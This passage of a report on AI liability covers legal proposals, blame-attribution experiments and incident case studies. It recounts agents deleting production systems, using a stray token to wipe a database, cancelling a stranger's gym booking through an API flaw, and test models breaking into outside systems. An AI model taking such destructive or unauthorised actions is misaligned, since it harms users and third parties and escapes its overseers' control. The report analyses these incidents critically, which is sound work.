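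The commenter's argument is stronger for a service like B's, whose logs would normally show which model sent the command, while Ramakrishnan's is stronger for models that anyone can download. Neither rule gives A much reason to look for problems that nobody else is likely to discover, so Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers investigate.

Within tort law, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, largely because an AI system can also benefit other people. A model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the attacks but get no credit for the ones the model helped to prevent. Herbosch accepts that such benefits matter but would deal with them mainly through insurance or subsidies.

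Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help victims. If a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer had been careless. Developers would also have a duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. At present, American negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances, so a café that lost a day's trade because the taps were dry might get nothing. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, suggest using technical research to establish which harms are foreseeable and what developers can reasonably do about them, which courts would need to know to apply any negligence rule.

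Another way to encourage openness is to offer immunity. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot", which developers would get in exchange for measures such as outside audits and published information. The "stick" is ordinary liability, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. With immunity, A would have less to fear from its own test results. But the households would lose their claim against A, so immunity would be hard to defend without the fund.

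### Moving the cost by contract

Dean Ball (2025), in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, doubts that tort law is the right tool. He points out that many American innovations, including COVID vaccines and commercial rocket launches, had protection from liability, and he fears that lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. He also compares tort cases to a casino, in which only the luckiest win large sums. But he doesn't think AI developers can rely on escaping liability for much longer, and he isn't sure that they should.

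Ball would rather divide the risk by contract. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use, so a developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return for taking part, developers would be protected from tort claims. Ball doesn't intend the scheme to cover catastrophes.

A reader of Ball's essay objected that the difficult cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. The households, for example, never agreed to anything with A or B. Ball says that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders and that lawmakers could set minimum standards. Without such standards, A and C would decide between themselves how much the town's water was worth.

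Contracts already move a good deal of the cost between companies. According to Ball, developers generally supply software "as is" and disclaim all liability, in long agreements that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. Open-source tools for building agents often come with the MIT licence, a short standard text with the same effect. A seller that accepts some liability may insist on capping it, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Some contracts contain an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. Cloud computing companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses, Ball says, but a customer can also indemnify the seller.

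Suppose C pays B $20,000 a year under a contract with a cap of this kind, and the households win $2 million from C. C can recover at most $20,000 from B, which is 1% of the loss. If C has also promised to indemnify B, C will end up paying for claims the households win against B. If the contract also requires a person to approve any command that could affect the public, C has broken it by leaving that step out and may not recover even the $20,000.

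The approval clause makes economic sense if C can add the step for $50. The cap is harder to justify because it leaves B with so little of the loss that B has almost no financial reason to make approval the default for all its customers.

Some economists would argue from the *Coase theorem* that it hardly matters who bears the loss at first, because parties who can bargain freely and cheaply will agree on the best precautions anyway. If integrators bear every loss in the earlier example, each should be willing to pay up to $120 more for a safer model. A could charge each of its 20,000 customers an extra $60, collect $1.2 million and make a profit on the retraining.

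That works only if customers can tell that the new model is safer. Herbosch doubts they can, because even the developer can't fully predict what its model will do, and adds that experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem. Ball also thinks customers would need better information, and wants developers to publish basic facts about a model's training, reliability and test results.

A small integrator has little bargaining power even if it is well informed, because a developer with thousands of customers has no reason to rewrite its terms for one of them. A large utility could probably negotiate better terms. Ball's AI negotiators would make bargaining cheaper, but they wouldn't help C much if every company with a comparable model insisted on the same cap. C could then choose only whether to accept the terms and, if it accepted them, how much to let the agent do.

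### When a company can't pay

Liability is also a weak incentive for a company that couldn't pay for the harm. Suppose C has assets of $500,000, and its agent has a 2% chance of causing $5 million of damage. A $20,000 precaution that removed 90% of the risk would reduce the expected damage by $90,000. But C can't lose more than its $500,000, so the precaution would reduce C's own expected loss by only $9,000, and C wouldn't take it.

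Large developers can be in the same position if the harm is big enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three levels of safety:

| Cost of safety measures | Risk that remains | Expected damage | Developer's expected loss if it must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
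| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The most expensive level is best for society, but under strict liability the developer does best with the cheapest, which costs it $60 million in all. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives, because a developer that spends more is more likely to persuade a jury that it was careful, and so to keep its assets. That could make the middle level worthwhile. But on these figures the top level wouldn't be worth the money for the developer under either rule. With no safety measures, the risk would be 2% and the developer's expected loss only $100 million.

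Compulsory insurance could help with the smaller harms. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond. If C had to insure itself for the full $5 million, an insurer that checked C's precautions would have good reason to charge a much lower premium if C added them.

Without such a requirement, a rule that made only the integrator liable would be easy to exploit. One commenter on the no-fault proposal predicted that people would set up a limited company just to run their AI and take on any liability. A large business could similarly have a small subsidiary connect its agents. The households could then win against the subsidiary and still receive almost nothing, which is a good reason to let them also claim against A and B if those companies were careless too.

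## Experiments on whom people blame

If the households sued all three companies in the United States, a jury might have to divide the fault among them. Psychologists study how ordinary people make such judgements by giving them short stories about accidents involving AI and asking who caused the harm and who is to blame.

### The hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with adults in the UK and the US. In the basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention crime, but the AI decides the best method is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They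 also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party.

In Study 1, 50 people gave the AI an average causality rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. The blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee.

This result has several possible explanations, because the AI acted last, chose the crime and was the only party to break a rule. In Study 2, which helped to separate these explanations, one group read that Brown had explicitly told the AI to break into the accounts. The AI still did the hacking, but Brown scored 82 for causality and the AI 62.2, so being closest to the harm was not enough for participants to see the AI as the main cause.

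Another group read about an even more independent AI. Brown told it only that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself to seek power and to rob the bank for that purpose. The ratings were almost the same as when he had asked it for money. People seemed to care who had chosen the crime, and once the AI had chosen it, it made little difference that the AI had also chosen its own goal.

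Study 3 swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. When the AI told him to do it, participants rated Brown well above the AI, although participants in Study 2 had rated whoever gave the order above whoever obeyed it. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose the crime, he scored 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice. People apparently see a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same position.

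Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has less freedom to depart from its instructions. Calderonio makes the stronger claim that a program can't refuse a task. Participants didn't go that far, since they still gave an AI that followed a criminal order a blame rating of 47 out of 100.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

Study 4 added the system's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the version where he asks only for money, the developer had not tested the AI enough, and Brown went grocery shopping while it worked.

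Study 5 left the developer out and described the AI as two components. A language model planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" carried them out. These are the average causality ratings from Studies 2 to 5:

| Study | Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brown orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Brown asks only for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 3 | AI orders the hack, Brown does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
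| 3 | AI asks only for money, Brown chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | Brown orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Brown asks only for money, developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Brown orders the hack | 88.7 | Model 51.8, tool 56.7 | – |
| 5 | Brown asks only for money | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | – |

Participants rated the developer's blame at about 80 in both versions of Study 4, although it had acted long before the hack. When Brown asked only for money, they blamed the developer most, giving it 82.2 against 68.5 for the AI and 36.4 for Brown. When he ordered the hack, they blamed him most but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the result.

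Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowered people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their figures support a narrower claim, because the causality rating for Brown, the user, fell from 50.9 to 38.1 when he asked only for money but didn't fall when he ordered the hack. When he asked only for money, the AI's rating also fell, from 79.5 to 73.3. That drop was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between it and Brown's drop. The ratings with and without the developer also came from separate groups of people, who read somewhat different stories. Even so, the fall in Brown's rating is surprising, because the shopping trip in the story with the developer gave people an extra reason to blame him.

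Brown's rating fell much further in Study 5, to 25, although the story had no new people in it. Carro and Lagnado think that people spread responsibility across the AI's components, leaving less for Brown. The task didn't require this, because participants rated each party on a separate scale. People often seem to judge as if blaming one party reduces another's blame, though Kiener may be right that it need not.

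None of the five studies included a person or company in C's position, so Study 5 does not test the connection argument, although participants rated the part that acted above the part that planned. The part that acted was a software tool that "had access to the necessary resources", and participants never learned who had given it that access. The gap between the tool and the model was also fairly small, and it was not significant when Brown ordered the hack. At most, the result suggests that closeness to the harm still matters when two parties are of the same kind. Earlier research found the same with two humans, one of whom carried out the other's order.

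### Studies that come close to an integrator

In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a human or AI therapist whose work had a bad outcome. Participants also judged the AI's developer and the professional who had recommended the therapist. They rated the human and AI therapists similarly. The professional is a little like an integrator, having brought the AI and the patient together, but recommending a service is different from giving software control of something.

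Other studies combine parties that the connection argument distinguishes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had people rank the user, the AI and "the AI system's developer or deployer", so a respondent who blamed only the developer or only the deployer could not say so.

The closest match to this report's question is one of four stories in an experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The owner of an electronics shop manages a web server that he shares with his neighbour, who runs a restaurant. The restaurant owner gives the server's password to an AI system and asks it to fix his slow website. The system finds the disk full, wrongly assumes that the older files are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the shop owner, who loses $100,000.

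The restaurant owner was both the user and the person who gave the AI its access. The shop owner set up the shared account, but he was also the victim and had ignored two emails recommending backups. One company both developed the AI and put it into service. After the researchers ruled out blaming the AI, participants put an average of 41% of the fault on the shop owner. We can't tell how much of that was for sharing the server and how much was for the missing backups.

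A direct test would describe the same accident to everyone and vary only how the agent got its access. In the pump example, one group would read that C had deliberately given the agent control of the pump, another that C had done so by mistake, and a third that the agent had found a password. Without such a test, we can only extrapolate that people would probably blame C heavily for ignoring safety advice. Study 4 suggests they might blame A just as much if they also learned that A had hardly tested its model.

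### Drivers and automated cars

Research on car crashes is older and has used larger samples. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers, one to drive and the other to step in if necessary. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated the human and either the car or the company that designed it.

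In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the second driver, and it made little difference whether that was the human or the machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

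The size of this second effect varied widely. In the first two studies, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale. In the last study, which used realistic newspaper articles and a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was less than 3 points.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, seem to have found the opposite. In two studies with 198 and 317 people, participants blamed machine drivers somewhat more than human drivers for the same mistakes. They blamed the machine more even when the situation was especially hard for a machine, such as having to cross a line illegally to get round a stationary vehicle. One possible reason is that people hold machines to a higher standard, but the researchers had no data to confirm this.

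The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues showed each participant only human drivers or only machine drivers, and each driver was alone in control. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a human and a machine that had failed together. In one of their studies, the machine scored 75.6 when it was the only driver but 59.5 when it made the same mistake while a human was supposed to be watching it. Adding a human supervisor therefore takes some blame off the machine, and probably off the manufacturer too, since participants treated the car and its maker alike.

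The bank studies mostly fit the same pattern. When Brown asked only for money, only the AI had done something seriously wrong, and people blamed the AI. When either Brown or the AI ordered the crime and the other carried it out, people blamed Brown more than the AI, whichever role he had.

The extra blame for humans may depend on the human having been in charge. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two of their three studies, people gave more blame to whichever party had broken a norm, and this effect did not differ between humans and machines.

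Brown's shopping trip is harder to explain. He left the AI unsupervised, as an inattentive driver does, yet people blamed him much less than the AI. Perhaps everyone knows a driver has to watch the road, but few people think they have to watch an AI assistant. If so, the public's view of C would depend partly on whether people expect a water company to supervise its agents.

### Mock jurors

Nguyen and colleagues designed the experiment with the shared server to resemble a jury's task. They taught 199 Americans a simplified legal test of fault that combines carelessness, the but-for test and foreseeability. Each participant then divided 100% of the fault in two of the four stories. Just over a third of participants assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one story.

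The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. Anyone who regards the AI as its company's tool would presumably move that share to the company. One participant who did so reasoned that if a machine can't answer for the harm, its creator should.

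Some of that is arithmetic. If a participant first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, removing the AI and scaling up the other shares produces about 12%, 47% and 41%. The victim's and user's shares rise, but not relative to the company's. In 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could make this adjustment, the user or victim gained more than scaling would explain. So the blame people place on an AI system doesn't necessarily shift to its company. One participant put 65% of the fault for the lost data on the AI and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

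Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who think of an AI as having a mind blame it more and blame the humans involved less. This lends some support to the worry that talk of AI "going rogue" helps AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and believing that AI systems have minds. However, they asked about the AI systems that participants use in daily life, so the answers may not reflect how participants thought about the AI in the story.

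Participants' judgements of fault were mostly consistent with their views on whether each party ought to have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, participants gave the one that met more of these conditions at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons.

The participants all had university degrees, and they read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas real juries hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. Awad and colleagues nevertheless fear that juries will be too lenient on carmakers when a human also made a mistake, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed. They point out that American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants before the 1960s, because people blamed crashes on bad driving. A bias of 3 points wouldn't matter much in most trials, but one of 17 points could.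 A tendency to blame the human also doesn't always protect the company from liability. In 2025, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla.

### Popular judgement and deserved blame

Carro and Lagnado say that they aim to describe how people judge, not how people should judge. Their findings still matter to the law, because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. When people blame those who intended a harm, or who could and should have prevented it, they also apply much the same conditions as philosophers.

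But people's blame ratings also change for reasons unrelated to what anyone deserves. Brown made the same request in Studies 2 and 5, yet his average blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2 when the researchers described the AI's components. Ratings of C could fall in the same way if a newspaper explained how B's software works, or rise if it left A out of the story.

It isn't always clear what participants mean by blame. Awad and colleagues note that people who blame a car may want to punish its manufacturer, or may mean only that the car caused the death, as we might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Causality ratings are also hard to interpret. In Study 4, participants gave Brown 85.7 for causing the hack he had ordered, but rated the chance that it would have happened without him at 58.8 out of 100. Neither the but-for test nor the formal degrees of responsibility built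 on it would clearly produce both answers.

A judgement can also be unfair even when most people agree with it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that people hold the human driver primarily responsible when a partly automated car crashes. Yet drivers find it difficult to take over suddenly, and the researchers think it unreasonable to expect them to stay alert enough to do so. Similarly, if nine people in ten blamed an employee at C who had approved the "off" command, that would matter to C's lawyers, but the employee might still be in a moral crumple zone.

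## Incidents in which the parties disputed the blame

Companies have blamed their own staff after accidents with AI agents. In February 2026, after the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's own agents had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business, Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". Blame was harder to assign in two other disputes that year, over a startup's deleted database and a gym's waiting list, because several companies had supplied parts of each system.

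### Amazon's Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes to a system that customers use, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's account of the newspaper's report. Amazon built the agent, ran it, connected it to its own cloud and employed the engineers. No other company took part in the dispute, whichever model Kiro used.

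Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. A role (a set of permissions attached to an account) had the wrong settings, which the company said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It added that the outage had affected only the service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence".

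The engineers meant Kiro to make changes. Gizmodo reported that two people normally have to approve what Kiro proposes, but this time the agent was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. According to Amazon, the engineer had those permissions by mistake.

The wrong settings made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it happened. A human engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might well have tried something less drastic first. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. If Kiro did, both the permissions and its choice of plan were causes under the but-for test. AI's involvement would be a coincidence only if a person would have chosen the same plan.

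Amazon did not say in its statement who set up the role, so it is also unclear which user made the "user error". If an administrator set it up, the engineer working with Kiro may have done nothing worse than rely on permissions the company had provided. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems, and that "AI or not", nobody should have so much access without a colleague's review. That supports Amazon's claim that the problem was access, but it puts the fault with whoever sets Amazon's access rules, who may be several levels above the engineer.

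Afterwards Amazon required a colleague's review for access to live systems. It could therefore have prevented the accident, and it may have had reason to. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that at least two outages had occurred after engineers let an AI agent fix a problem by itself, and that they were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false. Still, even one such outage was foreseeable if the company let an agent use one engineer's permissions to bypass a two-person check.

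It would not have been unusual for the engineer to skip the check. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer its explanation. A flaw in Kiro would worry every customer who uses it, whereas a wrongly configured role is a problem only for Amazon. If Kiro deleted a customer's system in the same way, calling it "user error" would mean blaming the customer, which is a version of the connection argument.

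### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was the developer, Cursor's maker was the operator, and PocketOS was both integrator and user. A fourth company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's data, and its position was much like that of the pump controller's manufacturer.

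An AI coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It found a token for PocketOS's Railway account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Railway kept each volume's backups inside the same volume, so those were deleted too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, whose post on X is the main source for Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

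This is close to the version of the pump story in which the agent finds an engineer's password. The access was self-obtained, because the agent had to take a step to get control of the database, but two human errors made that possible. PocketOS had left the token where the agent could read it, and the token could do more than PocketOS realised. In Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), the founder explains that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domains and "would never have stored it" had anyone known that it could delete volumes. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* instead describes an agent that "was allowed to operate with production-level access", which suggests that PocketOS granted the access and makes the company look considerably worse.

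Crane complained that Cursor's agent had ignored its instructions. When he asked it for an explanation, its reply quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the agent had sent its command to Railway, so the rule didn't literally apply. A written rule is a weak safeguard in any case, because the model may not follow it. An analyst at Forrester Research made the same point to TechTarget after the Kiro outage, describing AI guardrails as "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". Cursor would have protected PocketOS better with software that blocked every deletion until a person approved it.

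According to Computing, Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor. Railway's programming interface (API), which other programs use to send it commands, deleted volumes without asking for confirmation. Crane complained that Railway's documentation buried the warning that deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Customers couldn't limit a token to particular actions, yet Railway was encouraging them to use coding agents. If so, Railway gave PocketOS both the opportunity and a reason to do what it did.

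Computing also observes that nobody could tell Crane to use a better model, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already well regarded. That helps to defend PocketOS's choice of tools, but not Anthropic, whose model output an irreversible command without checking what the command would delete. Training is one of the things that could make this rarer.

Many people on X thought Crane was at least as much at fault, because PocketOS had given important work to a kind of software known to make mistakes. TechSpot criticised the company for not keeping the agent strictly to a test environment. Crane would presumably reply that the agent *was* working in a test environment, and that the token let it act beyond that environment. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't keep the key to their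 live system "in a random file like this guy did". PocketOS also lacked a recent backup outside Railway; having one would have saved it most of the trouble, whatever had caused the deletion.

PocketOS should have kept the token secure even if it didn't know exactly what the token could do. It is less fair to criticise the company for not knowing, because a customer could hardly be expected to understand Railway's safeguards better than Railway's chief executive. Jake Cooper, who holds that post, seems to have been surprised himself. His first public reply was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), which takes the quotation from Crane.

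Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, a delayed deletion system that Mahmoud Abdelwahab had described on the company's blog before the accident. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. There was some reason for the difference, since software often needs to delete things without a person present. But a company that invites customers to use agents can expect those agents to send commands through the API, where nobody could undo a deletion.

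Railway recovered the data after two days. It also extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which Tom's Hardware read as an admission of some culpability. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's blog post about the accident, the company also delayed the deletion of backups and was making it easier to restrict tokens. Agents can now connect to Railway through a service that uses short-lived tokens and asks the customer to approve specific permissions.

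The delay protects every Railway customer, including those who leave tokens in the wrong place, so Railway was probably the company best placed to prevent this kind of loss. It is less clear which company was more to blame. PocketOS was careless with a credential, but it had not chosen to give the agent control of its database. Railway knew that deletion through the API was immediate and had already built the remedy. On Crane's account of the token, Railway looks at least as blameworthy as PocketOS, although PocketOS had connected the agent.

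### A stranger removed from a gym's waiting list

An Australian man named Andrew asked an AI agent to book him a place in a popular morning class at his gym, and the agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) first reported the incident on 10 August 2026, but it happened in April, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC report.

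Andrew was using OpenClaw, a free open-source framework that turns a language model into an agent, with Anthropic's Claude. Simon Willison (2026), who writes about software, identifies the model as Opus 4.6, the same one PocketOS had used. Anthropic was the developer, and Andrew was the operator, integrator and user. The company that made the gym's booking software had no part in connecting the agent to it.

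The agent first got round a limit on how far ahead members could book. It then found that the booking software's API would let one member cancel another's reservation. It used this to remove the person at the front of a waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. Andrew told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the software checked who was making a request to reserve a place or join a waiting list, but not a request to cancel, so the agent couldn't put the stranger back.

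Andrew had let the agent use his gym membership but hadn't given it control over other members' bookings. The agent gained that control by trying requests, so this is best described as self-obtained access. As at PocketOS, the access depended on someone's mistake, but here the mistake was made by the booking company, which had never agreed to deal with an agent.

#### What Andrew had asked for

Much of the case against Andrew depends on what he had asked for before the agent removed the stranger, and the published accounts disagree. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up the waiting list, and that it then removed the stranger. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and *Week in review* (2026), from the Australian cyber security organisation AusCERT, give the same order of events. The Next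 Web, citing the ABC, says that the agent had already cancelled the stranger's booking when Andrew asked.

The agent told Andrew, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", and said that he had "moved from #4 to #3 already". Its message doesn't show whether it ran the test before Andrew asked his question or between his question and its reply.

The security researcher Florian Roth, quoted by The Next Web, objects to describing the agent as out of control. He assumes that Andrew first asked whether it could put him at the top of the list, which the booking software had no legitimate way of doing. The criticism is reasonable up to a point, since people can only reach the front of a queue if everybody ahead of them leaves or gets pushed back. But asking whether something is possible is different from asking someone to do it, and Andrew might have expected the answer to be no.

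The stronger point against Andrew in this version is that the agent had already told him it had booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed, so he had good reason to expect that a question about the waiting list might lead it to break another rule. If the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked about the waiting list, he had asked only for a class, and most of the case against him disappears. He could still have made the agent wait for his approval before doing anything that affected other people, but few people would think of that when booking a gym class.

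#### The other candidates

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) defends Andrew by arguing that AI companies nearly always use bookings as their example of what agents are for. It asks whether he was supposed to add "without hacking anything" to his request for a class. This argument shifts some responsibility to developers that advertise agents for making bookings, and they have little basis for calling a booking request misuse. Anthropic did not respond to the ABC or to Engadget.

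Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age the case was a "textbook alignment failure", meaning the agent pursued the goal in a way its user didn't want. That suggests a fault in the model. But Shafiabady also criticised OpenClaw for giving models tools and access without strong guardrails, and thought the "real risk" lay in fragile systems like the gym's.

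Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, replied that the same thing could happen with any framework, and that the latest models from the leading developers would usually refuse to do it. If he is right on both points, the choice of model explains more of what happened than the choice of framework. But its rivals' having the same weakness is a poor defence of OpenClaw, because a framework can require approval for any action that affects somebody else's account. That would work even with a model that doesn't refuse.

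The booking company is the easiest to fault, because it left out a basic check, and any dishonest member could have exploited the gap. Like Empress, which left its diesel tap unlocked, the company helped to cause the harm. It would have owed the gym's members that check even if AI agents didn't exist. Its carelessness doesn't excuse anybody else. The company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters.

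None of these arguments makes Andrew's decision to connect the agent the main fault. The case for blaming him is that he set up OpenClaw and gave it his membership. But if the agent acted first, as one account has it, he had authorised it only to make his own bookings. The more serious faults were then that the model tried out an irreversible action on a real person and that the software accepted it. Who would have to pay under Australian law is a separate question, which one lawyer told the ABC was still unsettled.

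#### The official response

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published advice the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) treats the removal as an example of *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. It says the removal achieved "the task the user requested", which implies that Andrew had asked to move up the list.

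It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to approve their actions, particularly those that may affect other people or outside services. Online services should expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly, and companies that write software for websites should scan it for weaknesses and check users' identities properly. A gym booking looks like a low-risk task, so the advice to use agents only for such tasks might not have helped Andrew. An approval step could have helped if it had described the cancellation clearly.

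The notice contains no specific advice for companies that train models. This may only be because it was written for individuals, businesses and government bodies, so the omission does not show that ASD thinks Anthropic had no responsibility.

Andrew had the agent email the booking company about the flaw, and he approved the message before it was sent. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place.

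### The limits of incident reports

Nearly everyone who described these accidents stood to gain from a particular version of events. Amazon sells Kiro, Crane had angry customers, and Railway wanted to keep its customers. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious of his story. He later deleted his blog post about the events and declined a BBC interview. Engadget suspects that some stories about agents going too far serve as marketing by making the technology seem powerful. The gym story also appeared within weeks of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

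A party with an interest in the outcome can still give a true account, and parties sometimes admit things against their interest, as Railway did about its API. But many reports of an incident can rest on a single account. According to The Next Web, dozens of outlets repeated the gym story within a day. Most of what they published came from Andrew and his agent's messages, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence.

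The agents' explanations are even less reliable. A model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the conversation so far. At PocketOS that conversation would have included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question, which is enough to produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes what led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. Railway's records could confirm that the agent sent a deletion command, but not that it had "guessed" the command would affect only the test environment.

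Incident databases can introduce errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor whose entries include AI-generated summaries. The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records "significant data loss" without mentioning that Railway recovered the data. The entry also lists real estate among the affected industries, although PocketOS's customers rent out cars. Another entry, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), says both that the agent acted "autonomously" and that someone "misused" the AI system. Anyone using such entries to count how often users are to blame could classify the gym case either way.

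Even accurate reports couldn't show how often agents cause harm, because hardly anyone reports an agent that fixed a bug or booked a class without problems. Some accidents also stay private, and others become public only months later. Anonymous employees revealed the Kiro outage about two months after it happened, and the gym case became public after about four months.

If Willison is right about the gym agent's model, Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in both the PocketOS and the gym cases. It might be unusually prone to taking drastic steps, or it might have been popular with people who run agents. To tell which, and so to judge its developer fairly, one would need to know how many people had used it and how other models behave when they find a stray token or an unprotected cancel command.

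## Tests that separate the model's part from the connection's part

Investigators can find out how much a model contributed to an accident by putting other models in the same position and seeing what they do. Keeping the model and changing its surroundings shows how much the surroundings contributed. Anthropic tried both in 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, and the results changed its account of what had gone wrong.

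### The intrusions

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In a standard exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. But the exercises ran in an environment built by an outside firm, Irregular, and the machines in it were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

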